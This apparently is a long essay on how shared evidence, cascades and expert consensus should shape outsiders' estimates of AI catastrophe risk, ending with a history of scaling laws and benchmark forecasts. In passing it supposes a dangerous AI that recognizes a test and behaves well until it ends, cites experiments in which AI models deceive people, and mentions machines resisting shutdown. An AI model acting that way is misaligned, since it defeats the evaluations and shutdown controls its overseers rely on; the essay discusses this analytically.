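| 99 | 50% | 99% | 49 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99.9% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 99.99% | 1 |

Both people update correctly in every row. A ratio of 10 is fairly strong evidence, yet for these two priors it produces almost the widest possible gap between their percentages. The ratio has to pass 99 before the percentages are closer than they were at the start. The second person's odds are 99 times the first's in every row, and the percentages converge at the bottom of the table only because neither can go above 100%.

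If the evidence is instead ten times as probable when the claim is false, the two people's estimates fall to 0.1% and 9%, and the gap shrinks from 49 percentage points to 9. So a group's estimates of a risk can look more divided after alarming evidence and more united after reassuring evidence of equal strength, even though everyone reasons the same way in both cases.

A QuantEcon simulation shows how long full agreement can take. A skeptic initially expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time, and an optimist expects 89%. After 600 tosses, 64% of them heads, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point. But their probabilities still differ by as much as 23 points on some questions about the coin's long-run behavior, such as whether its true rate of heads is above 64%. This gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses, so reducing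 it to 5 points would take roughly 14,000 tosses. Similarly, people who make almost identical forecasts about next year's AI systems could still disagree about where the technology leads.

### When unlimited data are not enough

Evidence cannot bring people's beliefs closer together if it is equally probable under each hypothesis. Suppose a safe AI system would pass a test, and a dangerous one would also pass because it would recognize the test and behave well until it was over. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1. If one person starts with a 1% probability that the system is dangerous and another starts with 50%, they will still have those estimates after a thousand passes.

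Data can also rule out one explanation without helping readers choose between two others. *Aumann's Agreement Revisited* takes an example from Jaynes in which a woman tried to guess cards by extrasensory perception (ESP). She was right 9,410 times in 37,100 attempts, when chance alone would have given about 7,420. The score rules out luck, but the experiment may have been flawed. A reader who starts with a 2% probability for ESP and 0.5% for a flaw ends up at 80% for ESP. Another who starts with 0.0001% for ESP and 10% for a flaw ends up at 0.001%. If a flaw is as likely as ESP to produce such scores, more guesses in the same laboratory will not change either reader's probabilities.

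Acemoglu and colleagues found a less obvious obstacle to agreement. If people are even slightly unsure what the data would look like under each hypothesis, they can disagree forever. To illustrate their argument, suppose Alice and Bob read an endless series of test reports on whether a type of AI system is dangerous. Each report is either a warning or an all-clear. Alice is 99% sure that warnings will make up 70% of the reports if the systems are dangerous and 30% if they are safe, give or take half a point. Bob is equally sure, but his figures are 72% and 28%. Each leaves a 1% chance that the reports are worthless, so that any share of warnings is as likely for safe systems as for dangerous ones.

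If the share of warnings settles at 70%, Alice becomes almost certain that the systems are dangerous. Bob expected 72%, so he concludes that the reports are worthless and returns to his prior. At 72%, their roles are reversed. If their priors were 1/3 and 2/3, they will stay at least a third apart whatever the share is. Before seeing the reports, each is nearly certain that they will learn the truth and that the other won't.

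This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins, because Alice and Bob come to agree perfectly about how many future reports will be warnings and disagree only about what the warnings mean. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that people usually care about the meaning, since an economist judging a policy wants to know its effect and has little interest in forecasting other economists' estimates.

Doubts about what signals mean are often sensible. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a search for a secret nuclear weapons program, where radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue at every site in the country would suggest that the instruments were faulty. For every model in which people would otherwise agree, they can construct some vanishingly small doubt that prevents agreement, but many other small doubts do not. In their main example, disagreement persists if people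 think surprising frequencies are only moderately improbable, and disappears if the probabilities people assign to those frequencies fall off as steeply as a normal distribution. They also show that people with small enough doubts can agree closely for a long time before their beliefs diverge again.

### Moving apart on the same evidence

A commenter on *Aumann's Agreement Revisited* asked whether these ideas could explain people who update in opposite directions. Psychologists call this belief polarization. Unlike the group polarization that Sunstein described, it does not require people to talk to each other. Many psychologists have treated it as plainly irrational.

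Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when the same evidence would move ideal Bayesians in the same direction and when it could move them apart. Suppose two doctors disagree about which of two diseases a patient has, and then see a test showing high cholesterol. If they agree on how probable this result is under each disease, they must move in the same direction. But suppose the result also depends on the patient's blood sugar, so that high cholesterol is 90% likely with Disease 1 and low blood sugar, or with Disease 2 and high blood sugar, and 10% likely otherwise. One doctor gives Disease 1 a probability of 60% and low blood sugar 80%. The other gives them 40% and 20%. After the test, their probabilities for Disease 1 are 81% and 19%. They move apart because they disagree about the patient's blood sugar, which a further test could settle.

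Jern and colleagues prove that people who agree on how all the factors are connected can change their beliefs in opposite directions only if some background factor affects the evidence without acting through the hypothesis. This also applies when their beliefs move toward each other. If a skeptic's estimate of AI risk rises and a worried researcher's falls after both read the same report, they must have understood the report differently.

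Jern and colleagues use this analysis to reinterpret several well-known experiments. In a 1991 experiment, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a real breakdown that engineers had safely contained, and each side became more confident in its view. Someone who thinks breakdowns are inevitable could take the containment as a sign of safety, while someone who thinks a safe plant should never break down could take the breakdown as a sign of danger. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study that found it deterred crime and one that found it did not, and each side again grew more confident. Readers could do this rationally if they thought that most experts disagreed with them and that researchers' opinions biased the results of their studies. With the probabilities Jern and colleagues assume, a supporter's confidence that the death penalty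 deters crime rises from 80% to about 88%, and an opponent's falls from 20% to about 12%.

Jern and colleagues offer these as possible explanations and do not claim that the participants actually reasoned this way. They also simulated how often divergence would happen if the probabilities were chosen at random. It happened in only about 5% to 12% of cases, even in the arrangements that allow it.

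Standard Bayesian accounts also cannot explain changes of mind that people predict in themselves. A standard Bayesian's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so anyone who expects to become more worried on balance should already be more worried. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that predictable polarization therefore breaks the standard Bayesian rules, whatever people's background beliefs. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst adds that people who sort themselves into ideological groups often do change their beliefs predictably. An example would be a student who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% but expects a year in the field to raise that to 25%. Dorst thinks predictable polarization can still be rational, but only if we give up some of the standard assumptions.

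### Whether evidence permits more than one rational belief

Philosophers have asked whether two people with exactly the same evidence could disagree without either having made a mistake. Lederman holds that any body of evidence supports only one fully rational opinion, which implies that they could not. Philosophers call this view the *uniqueness thesis* and its denial *permissivism*.

Roger White (2005) defended uniqueness, the view that evidence always singles out one rational attitude for everybody. He argued that if the same evidence made both belief and disbelief rational, weighing it carefully would seem no better a way to the truth than taking a pill that produced one of the two at random. Kelly, in *Online Papers*, describes a reply to White that rejects uniqueness. Miriam Schoenfield (2014) answers the pill worry by pointing out that people can reasonably weigh evidence by different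 standards. Each person thinks their own standards are a good guide to the truth, so they have a reason to follow them rather than take the pill.

Uniqueness is the harder view to defend, because a single exception would refute it. Schoenfield suggests that belief in God is such an exception. According to *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*, a defender can reply that when two people disagree, one has made a mistake or they have different evidence. The defender can also say that the only rational attitude is an imprecise one that includes both people's more specific opinions. In *Impermissive Bayesianism*, Meacham (2013) argues that White's case against permissive views fails.

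If permissivism is true, shared evidence will produce agreement only among people who weigh it in similar ways. AI safety researchers may weigh it similarly because they had the same teachers, or because the field attracts people who already found a certain style of argument convincing. Shared evidence would then explain only part of their agreement, and selection could explain the rest. If uniqueness is true, all fully rational people with the same evidence would agree, but nobody has a method for working out the one correct probability of an AI catastrophe. If the only rational attitude is a broad range of probabilities, a group that agreed closely on 25% would be more precise than its evidence allowed.

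### Where direct evidence is thin

Estimates of existential risk from AI rest on indirect evidence and theoretical arguments, which are unlikely to have the enormous likelihood ratios needed to make priors unimportant.

At the 2026 summit, the middle half of estimates ran from 14% to 50%, a factor of about six in odds. If the people at each end had updated on shared evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, they would have started at about 1.6% and 9%. The evidence would have raised both estimates but widened the gap between them from about 7 points to 36. A shared likelihood ratio can therefore explain why a whole group became more worried, but not why its members' odds are similar.

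A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposes reporting the probability and the amount of evidence separately. Imagine a die on which you have seen three of the six sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the *Belief* in a star, as Lohn calls it, is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. If you judge only by the sides you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

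Lohn divides an expert's opinion into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. Then

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, probability = C / (C + N)

Lohn applies this to a study in which a skeptical group put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. These estimates are 250 times apart, yet the two groups could have the same Belief:

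| Group | For catastrophe (C) | Against (N) | Ignorance (I) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

On these figures, the groups would agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much is unknown. More evidence for catastrophe would therefore not address their dispute. Lohn offers this only as a mathematical possibility, and thinks the arguments the groups actually gave suggest that their Beliefs differed. The concerned group's 25% would also be very sensitive to small changes, since it depends on the ratio of two tiny numbers. If N were 0.0005 instead of 0.0015, the probability would be 50%.

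To find out what experts mean, Lohn recommends asking them for the usual probability, and also how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers can make a large difference when someone combines opinions. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, one standard rule gives about 4%.

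When experts have read the same articles, their opinions are not independent and have to be combined differently. In another of Lohn's examples, two experts have Beliefs of 4.5% and 6%, and both are 70% ignorant. If their evidence is independent, the same standard rule gives a combined Belief of about 7.8%, higher than either expert's. If they are interpreting the same evidence, Lohn uses a method closer to averaging, which gives 5.2%.

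Lohn admits that the available rules can give different and sometimes paradoxical results, and that experts may be worse at judging Belief and Plausibility than probability, which they have practiced more. The method therefore may not produce better forecasts. It is more useful for finding where people disagree, and for showing when two people who both say 25% have very different reasons.

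## What an outsider can infer from agreement based on shared evidence

If AI safety researchers agree because they all read the same evidence and read it well, then their agreement isn't the result of talking each other into their views or of employers hiring them for those views. But it would also weaken any argument that relies on how many of them agree, because more people reading the same evidence doesn't add to that evidence.

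The four researchers moved from 10% to 25% by pooling their observations, which had a combined likelihood ratio of 3. An outsider who also starts at 10% and trusts them should move to 25% too. If the outsider mistakenly thinks the four worked separately, the outsider will treat each estimate of 25% as independent evidence with a ratio of 3. Four such ratios multiply to 81, which takes the outsider from 10% to 90%.

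### More judges, same evidence

A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 gives a mathematical basis for the idea that a large majority is probably right. It assumes that a group of judges votes on a yes-or-no question, that each judge has the same chance of being right, which is above 50%, and that their errors are independent. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100%. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 judges is right about 98% of the time.

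Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, pointed out that this independence requires every new judge to bring a new item of evidence, as if each had seen the crime scene from a different angle. Real jurors all hear the same witnesses. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, every juror will learn of the hair, and a larger jury will be no less likely to be misled by it.

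In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects the evidence, and only the evidence affects the votes. They define an ideal reading of the evidence, which is the verdict that the best possible reader would reach without knowing the truth. Each juror has a better than even chance of matching it. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal reading, but the ideal reading is itself wrong whenever the evidence is misleading. Let *q* be the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and suppose it is the same whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Let *M* be the probability that the majority matches the ideal reading. Then

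P(majority is right) = *qM* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *M*)

The last term covers cases in which the majority is right by luck because it misreads misleading evidence. As *M* approaches 1, the expression approaches *q*. The table assumes that *q* is 70%, that judges with separate evidence are each right 60% of the time, and that judges with the same evidence each match the ideal reading 60% of the time.

| Number of judges | Majority right, separate evidence | Majority right, same evidence |
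|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 54% |
| 11 | 75% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 69% |
| No limit | 100% | 70% |

In earlier models that allowed for jurors who follow opinion leaders, moderate dependence slowed the jury's approach to certainty but did not prevent it. Shared evidence, by contrast, limits the jury's reliability no matter how many jurors there are.

An outsider usually knows how the judges voted and wants to infer whether the claim is true. If the outsider starts with a prior of 10% and ten judges with separate evidence all accept the claim, each vote has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, and together the votes raise the probability to about 87%. If the judges share their evidence, even a unanimous vote of ten million has a ratio of at most 70/30, which raises the probability to only 21%. Dietrich and List conclude that some defendants could never be convicted beyond reasonable doubt, however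 large the jury. To get from 10% to 95%, the outsider would need a kind of shared evidence that wrongly supports the claim less than about 0.6% of the time.

They also found that the size of the majority hardly matters in a very large jury. If each juror matches the ideal reading 60% of the time, a 60% to 40% vote is enough to identify that reading, and a unanimous vote could add nothing more.

Agreement on shared evidence can assure an outsider that people have read the evidence properly. In the table, this raises the figure from 54% to almost 70%. The assurance is more useful to someone who can't read the evidence than to someone who already has. *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, a research plan from Uppsala University, gives the example of a person who studies complicated weather data and becomes fairly confident that next year will be rainy. An expert then confirms that the data justify exactly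 this degree of confidence. The person has a reason to keep the estimate, but no reason to raise it.

Selection can remove even this assurance, because a poll of the field leaves out people who found the evidence reassuring and never joined it. Both versions of the jury theorem require the outsider to count everyone who examined the evidence, including those people.

### Followers and checkers

People can also agree because some of them copy others. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A novice who has counted the guru's opinion gains no further evidence by counting the followers' opinions, even though each follower is as reliable as the guru.

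Goldman proves this with likelihood ratios. Suppose Alice believes a claim, and Bob then comes to believe it too. Bob's agreement is worth

P(Bob agrees with Alice | claim true) / P(Bob agrees with Alice | claim false)

If Bob follows Alice blindly, he is certain to agree with her whether she is right or wrong, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and his agreement should not change the outsider's view. The same is true if Bob follows Alice only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as he is equally likely to follow her when she is wrong. His agreement supports her view only if he is more likely to agree when she is right. That could be because he has his own evidence, or because he listens to her reasons, looks for objections she missed, and accepts her view only after answering them.

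The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice could assume experts are independent unless there is evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field have very often been influenced by the same third person. His objection seems right for AI safety, where newcomers tend to start by reading the same few authors.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that people who depend on others can still add something if they use their own judgment. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* examines her argument through the case of Chad, a student who copies an exam answer from his classmate Beth. On Lackey's view, Chad's agreement counts for something if he double-checked the answer or at least considered whether Beth was good at logic.

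Suppose Beth is right five times out of six. If Chad copies her answers without checking them, their shared answers are right 83% of the time. If he catches half of her mistakes and never rejects a correct answer, the answers they agree on are right 91% of the time. If he works alone and is as accurate as Beth, the answers they agree on are right 96% of the time. Checking can therefore provide a good part of the reliability that independent work would have added.

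Barnett accepts that checking matters but thinks Lackey goes too far in rejecting the usual rule about dependent opinions. On Barnett's account, an additional opinion is worthless if someone who knew the earlier opinions could have predicted it with certainty. If Chad always double-checks but is known never to change an answer, his agreement adds no evidence. If he copies only from people he considers reliable, an outsider can infer from his copying Beth that he considers her reliable, but learns nothing if they already knew that.

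This account also applies to people who have never met. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. If they all say that a certain chicken is male, an outsider should be 90% confident that they are right, the same as if only one person had said it. If one person using a different method that is also 90% reliable says the chicken is female, the outsider should consider male and female equally likely, even though millions of people say it is male.

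Arguments about AI can work like the chicken method. According to one well-known argument, almost any goal would give a capable machine a reason to stop people from switching it off. If everyone who accepts the premises ends up worried, the thousandth person's agreement adds very little evidence, even if that person lives on another continent and thought of the argument alone.

*The Wisdom of the Crowd* distinguishes agreement among people who reached a view separately from agreement that emerges when people expose their views to criticism. Both can be good reasons to trust a view, but they are hard to combine because people who criticize each other's views usually influence each other. Miller objects to Goldman's emphasis on independence partly for this reason. Large groups of scientists divide up the work and rely on each other's results, and they can learn far more this way than the same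 people could in isolation. An outsider should therefore look at how often AI safety researchers catch each other's mistakes. A case where one researcher's objection changed colleagues' minds is better evidence of this than a long list of people who agree.

### Reasonable people who settle on a mistake

Everyone in a group can reason correctly and still leave most of the group's information unused. In an *information cascade*, one person after another reasonably copies earlier choices, so their own information never reaches the others. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) works out the mathematics of a simple case.

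Suppose that AI risk is equally likely to be serious or not, and that researchers decide one after another whether to work on it. Each researcher has a private impression, which is alarming with probability 60% if the risk is serious and 40% if it isn't. Each can see what earlier researchers chose, but not their impressions.

1. Alice has only her own impression. It is alarming, so she joins.
2. Bob can tell from Alice's choice that her impression was alarming. If his is too, he joins. If his is reassuring, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. He joins.
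3. Carol's impression is reassuring. She knows that Alice's was alarming and that Bob's probably was, though he may have tossed a coin. Together, the three facts put the chance of a serious risk at 53%, so she joins as well.
4. Carol would have joined whatever her impression was, so her choice tells David nothing about it. He is in the same position as she was, and he joins, as does everyone after him.

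A cascade of refusals can start in the same way. If the risk is serious, there is a 48% chance that the first two people start a cascade of joining and a 28% chance that they start a cascade of refusals. Otherwise they make opposite choices, and the third person is in the same position as Alice was. After ten people, the chance that no cascade has begun is below 0.1%. In the long run, the group ends up in the correct cascade 63% of the time, which is hardly better than the 60% Alice achieves alone. A vote among 101 people who each followed their own impression would be right 98% of the time. Better information helps the group, but even if each impression were right 80% of the time, it would still go wrong in about one case in seven.

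Cascades are also fragile. Carol is only 53% confident, and everyone who follows her knows that the whole line depends on a couple of early choices, so one new piece of public evidence can reverse it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of later work, includes among its real examples transplant patients who turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so.

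According to the same survey, the problem goes away if people can see each other's private information as well as their choices. Evidence then keeps accumulating, and people eventually settle on the right answer. In this example, sharing exact probabilities would work almost as well. Alice would say 60%, and Bob would say 69% if his impression was also alarming. If Carol then said 60%, everyone could tell that her impression had been reassuring. A cascade is therefore a smaller danger when AI safety researchers exchange estimates and reasons than when outsiders watch them take jobs, fund projects or sign statements, because those choices reveal little of what each person knew.

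Researchers who share evidence freely can all settle on the wrong answer. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated networks of researchers who choose between two methods. Each researcher tests whichever method currently looks better and updates correctly on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. Suppose an old treatment works 50% of the time and a new one works 60% of the time, though nobody knows this yet. The first trial of the new treatment succeeds in only three of ten patients, a result that bad luck will match or worsen about 5% of the time. If every researcher hears of it at once, they may all go back to the old treatment. They then gather no more evidence about the new one, so nobody discovers the mistake. If only a few colleagues hear of it, the others keep testing the new treatment and will probably find that it is better. In Zollman's simulations, sparsely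 connected networks took longer to reach agreement but more often agreed on the better method.

One possible example is doctors' agreement, for about thirty years from the mid-1950s, that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. An influential 1954 paper by Palmer, a prominent scientist, had seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria were responsible. In 1984, Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics, and in 2005 he and Robin Warren received a Nobel Prize for their work. According to Miller, Zollman attributes the long error to extreme views combined with the rapid sharing of information. Miller thinks this leaves out social causes. Supporters of the bacterial theory had low status, and drug companies earned more from antacids, which patients had to keep taking, than they could from a single course of antibiotics.

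AI safety looks somewhat like the densely connected network, at least among researchers who read the same few forums. If a disappointing early result led them all to abandon a way of making AI systems safe, they could agree that the problem was harder than it was. They could also agree too soon on a method that doesn't work and underestimate the danger. The model therefore gives no reason to expect their errors to lean toward alarm.

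### When knowledge is the best explanation

People can agree for good or bad reasons, so the philosopher Aviezer Tucker proposed in 2003 that outsiders should ask what best explains the agreement. Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* sets out the three conditions under which Tucker thought shared knowledge was the best explanation. The members must have agreed without coercion, unlike Soviet biologists, whom the state threatened if they rejected Trofim Lysenko's theories. The group must be large. It must also be "uniquely heterogeneous", meaning that no part of it shares some other feature, such as an ideology or a financial interest, that could explain why its members agree. Tucker compared this to a controlled experiment, where researchers can credit a drug with an effect if the patients have nothing else relevant in common.

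The philosopher Miriam Solomon had already questioned whether this is enough. She argued that people in the history of science have often accepted the same theory for different bad reasons. With ulcers, for example, the theory that nothing could live in stomach acid, doctors' respect for Palmer and the drug companies' profits all favored the same mistake. Tucker considered such coincidences too unlikely to matter in a large group, and he did not count an agreement as a consensus if anyone dissented. Miller replies that this standard is too strict. If each of 100 scientists has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, all 100 will accept it less than 1% of the time, but at least 90 will do so about 99% of the time. By the looser standard that people actually use, biases that happen to favor the same claim can easily produce a consensus.

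Miller asks the same question as Tucker but sets different conditions. An outsider has to rule out that the group was right by luck, that something misled everyone, and that the members agreed in public for reasons unrelated to the truth. The third happened in 1956, when leading American geneticists hid serious disagreements about safe doses in a joint report on the dangers of radiation, because they were afraid of losing authority to physicists and thought the public couldn't cope with uncertainty. AI researchers who want governments to act might feel a similar pressure to speak with one voice. The summit's leaders did not give in to it when they answered their survey, since their published estimates varied widely.

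Miller's three conditions are social calibration, apparent consilience of evidence and social diversity. A group can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. Miller does not discuss AI, but the conditions are easy to apply to it.

### Whether AI researchers agree about the same thing

*Social calibration* means that people use their main terms in the same way and accept the same standards of evidence. Miller's example of a failure is the agreement governments reached at the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. By one account, it held together because each country could interpret phrases such as "reproductive rights" as it liked. People can be socially calibrated and still disagree on some things. Physicists have rival interpretations of quantum mechanics, but they all use the same equations, so an outsider can trust the equations' predictions and leave the interpretations aside.

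The leaders polled before the 2026 summit did fairly well on AGI, for which the organizers had given them a definition. They did worse on existential risk, where they had different dangers and outcomes in mind. Even two people who both say 25% may have used different standards to turn arguments into that number.

An outsider could follow Miller's treatment of quantum mechanics and limit the consensus to what everyone in the group accepts. For the summit's leaders, this is roughly the claim that humanity faces at least a 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment this century. That is still alarming, but much weaker than the median estimate of 25%.

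### Whether the evidence comes from several directions

*Apparent consilience of evidence* means that different kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion. If several types of microscope show the same pattern in a sample, the pattern is probably real and not a flaw in one instrument. The consilience is only "apparent" because scientists have no neutral way to weigh all the evidence together. Miller asks only that the available evidence seem to agree, and that the group not ignore or suppress anything that seems to contradict it.

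The case for worrying about AI draws on theoretical arguments about machines that pursue goals, experiments in which existing AI models deceive people, and measurements of how quickly AI abilities have grown. Much of this evidence bears on different questions rather than converging on the same conclusion. The measurements help to show when very capable AI might arrive, and the experiments help to show whether such systems would misbehave. Neither provides much evidence about whether people could contain the damage. The case therefore depends partly on separate claims that must all be true, and strong evidence for one can't make up for weak evidence for another. Theory and experiment both bear on whether AI systems will pursue goals that their makers did not intend, so agreement on that point deserves more trust than agreement on the probability of a catastrophe.

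It is harder to tell whether researchers overlook contrary evidence. The researcher in the earlier example who kept quiet about a reassuring result would break Miller's condition, even if every other finding pointed to danger. Selection can have the same effect without anyone hiding anything, because skeptics who leave the field may stop raising their objections within it.

### Agreement across countries and professions

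*Social diversity* means that the people who agree differ in background, employer and interests. Miller explains why good evidence isn't enough by imagining a consensus that passive smoking is harmless. Chemical and public health studies all support it, but tobacco companies turn out to have helped pay for every one. The evidence still looks consistent, but the funding explains the agreement better than knowledge does. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

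Diversity is probably the condition the summit's leaders meet least well, given how the organizers chose whom to invite. Their interests may also favor the same conclusion. People who have built careers on preventing a disaster have a reason to think it likely, and people who sell AI have a reason to describe it as extremely powerful. But a company also has a reason to call its products safe, so an employee who warns against them may be speaking against their own interest.

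The philosopher Jacob Stegenga doubts that diversity is necessary. According to Miller, he thinks strict methods for assessing evidence can stop people from reading into it whatever they like, and that too much diversity can make this harder. That may be true in medicine, where researchers can compare randomized trials. Research on existential risk has no methods that strict, so it is more important to know who is interpreting the evidence.

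Agreement across countries can help an outsider judge why researchers agree, because scientists in different countries sometimes handle evidence differently. Miller mentions American and Italian physicists who interpreted similar gravitational-wave data very differently. If AI researchers in Beijing and London had trained in separate traditions, run their own experiments and reached the same level of concern, local fashion would be a poor explanation. If both groups had learned about the subject from the same English-language papers, an outsider should treat them more like two readers of one report, because their evidence would be the same.

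An engineer who tests how AI models behave and a historian who studies how governments lose control of new weapons have different methods and blind spots, so their agreement would be informative. By Goldman's reasoning, an economist who simply puts the engineer's estimate into an economic model would not make that estimate more credible. Agreement from converts outside AI safety, such as the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, counts for more than agreement from new recruits to a safety institute, because few people could have predicted it.

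Professions currently disagree about the size of the risk. AI researchers at large are less worried than safety specialists, and so are superforecasters, who often apply different standards of evidence. An outsider who wants a consensus broad enough to meet Miller's third condition must therefore accept a weaker claim than the specialists make.

A belief that fails these conditions may still be true, and the people who hold it may have excellent reasons. Miller holds only that their agreement gives outsiders no further reason to accept the belief. Outsiders who examine the arguments and find them convincing can be as worried as the specialists are, but they should not become more worried because 59 people who had read the same arguments were also convinced.

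## The scaling results of 2020 to 2023 and who changed their minds

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers learned that language models, AI systems trained to predict text, improve predictably as they get larger. Most of the results were public, and several well-known scientists said the results changed their minds. This makes the period the best historical case of shared evidence about AI. Researchers could learn a lot from the results about how soon very capable AI might arrive, but much less about how dangerous it would be.

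### A power law for language models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and measured the *loss* of each. Loss is a measure of error, and it is high when a model gave a low probability to the text that actually came next. With enough data and training, it depended on the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, in a simple way:

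loss = (constant / number of parameters)^0.076

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a cut of 16%. A model with a loss of 3 typically gives the correct next word, or piece of a word, a probability of about 5%. A model ten times as large would have a loss of about 2.5 and give it about 8%. Halving the loss would require about 9,000 times as many parameters.

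Each gain was small but dependable. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of text and computation (compute) used in training, and the law for compute held as compute varied by a factor of about a hundred million. The laws are curves fitted to measurements, and nobody had derived them from a theory that would guarantee they continue. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning, treats such a law as a local empirical model because its slope can differ between settings.

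OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early test of how much greater scale could improve a language model. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that it could often do a new task without further training when its instructions included a few examples. On one set of trivia questions, it got 64% right without examples and 71% with them, which matched or beat systems specially trained for the task under the same conditions. It still did badly on some tests of reading comprehension and logical inference.

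### Chinchilla and GPT-4

The 2020 paper's advice on how to use more compute turned out to be wrong. The paper recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2. To check this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

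Hoffmann and colleagues traced the error partly to Kaplan's team using the same training length and schedule for every model, which made short training runs look less useful than they were. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points to another difference. Kaplan's team left out the parameters that represent vocabulary and word position, while the Chinchilla team counted them.

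Many developers had followed the mistaken advice for two years, training models of very different sizes on about 300 billion pieces of text each. They resembled the closely connected researchers in Zollman's simulations, who all act on one early result. But one team kept experimenting and found the mistake. The correction changed the advice on how to scale models but gave no reason to doubt that scaling worked.

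According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), shortly after the company began training GPT-4, a successor to GPT-3, it used a scaling law to accurately predict the finished model's loss on a body of computer code. The prediction was based on models trained with as little as one ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on most of a set of programming problems. Other abilities were harder to predict. For example, larger models had done worse than smaller ones on one task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

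OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor scored around the bottom 10%. This became one of the model's best-known results, but GPT-4's ranking was probably too high. A reanalysis by Martinez, summarized in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of July test-takers, and at the 15th percentile of qualified attorneys on the written parts.

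The evidence was also becoming less widely shared. OpenAI published GPT-4's scores but withheld its size, training data and compute, so outsiders could not check the scaling prediction.

### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

People's memories of what they expected are unreliable, so forecasts written down beforehand are especially useful. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, began collecting such forecasts in August 2021. His group paid professional forecasters to predict the best score that any AI system would achieve on four benchmarks, or standard tests, by June 30 of each of the next four years. One benchmark, MATH, is a set of problems from mathematics contests, on which the best score at the time was 6.9%.

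*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the forecasters had predicted 12.7% for June 2022. The result was 50.3%, a level they had not expected until about 2025. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, predicting 57% when the result was about 68%. But they overestimated progress on a test of whether image recognition could withstand deliberate interference.

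The MATH result looks dramatic partly because of luck. The system that scored 50.3% came out on the day the forecasts were for. A day earlier, the record was still about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But luck with the date doesn't explain why the score arrived about three years earlier than they expected. Steinhardt had also paid a second group of forecasters, chosen for their good record and interest in AI, to predict the score for 2026. They gave only about a 25% chance that it would be above 50.3%.

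The forecast came from professional forecasters, although *AI's bewildering rate of change* (2024), a blog post that retells the story, attributes it to researchers. Steinhardt suspects that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse. His evidence is mostly anecdotal. He had been surprised that the forecasters expected so much progress, and at least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because it was far too hard for AI.

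Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. Accuracy on MATH reached 69.6%, and *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) shows that this was close to the middle of his predicted range. His record is a small but well-documented example of someone learning from public evidence. AI experts in a separate tournament also appeared to be doing better than superforecasters on these benchmarks, though that judgment relied partly on later forecasts because the final results were not yet in. One entrant in the tournament skipped the MMLU question, having known GPT-4's result for months before the public did. By July 2024, AI systems were solving more than 90% of the MATH problems, so the benchmark is now too easy to measure progress at the frontier.

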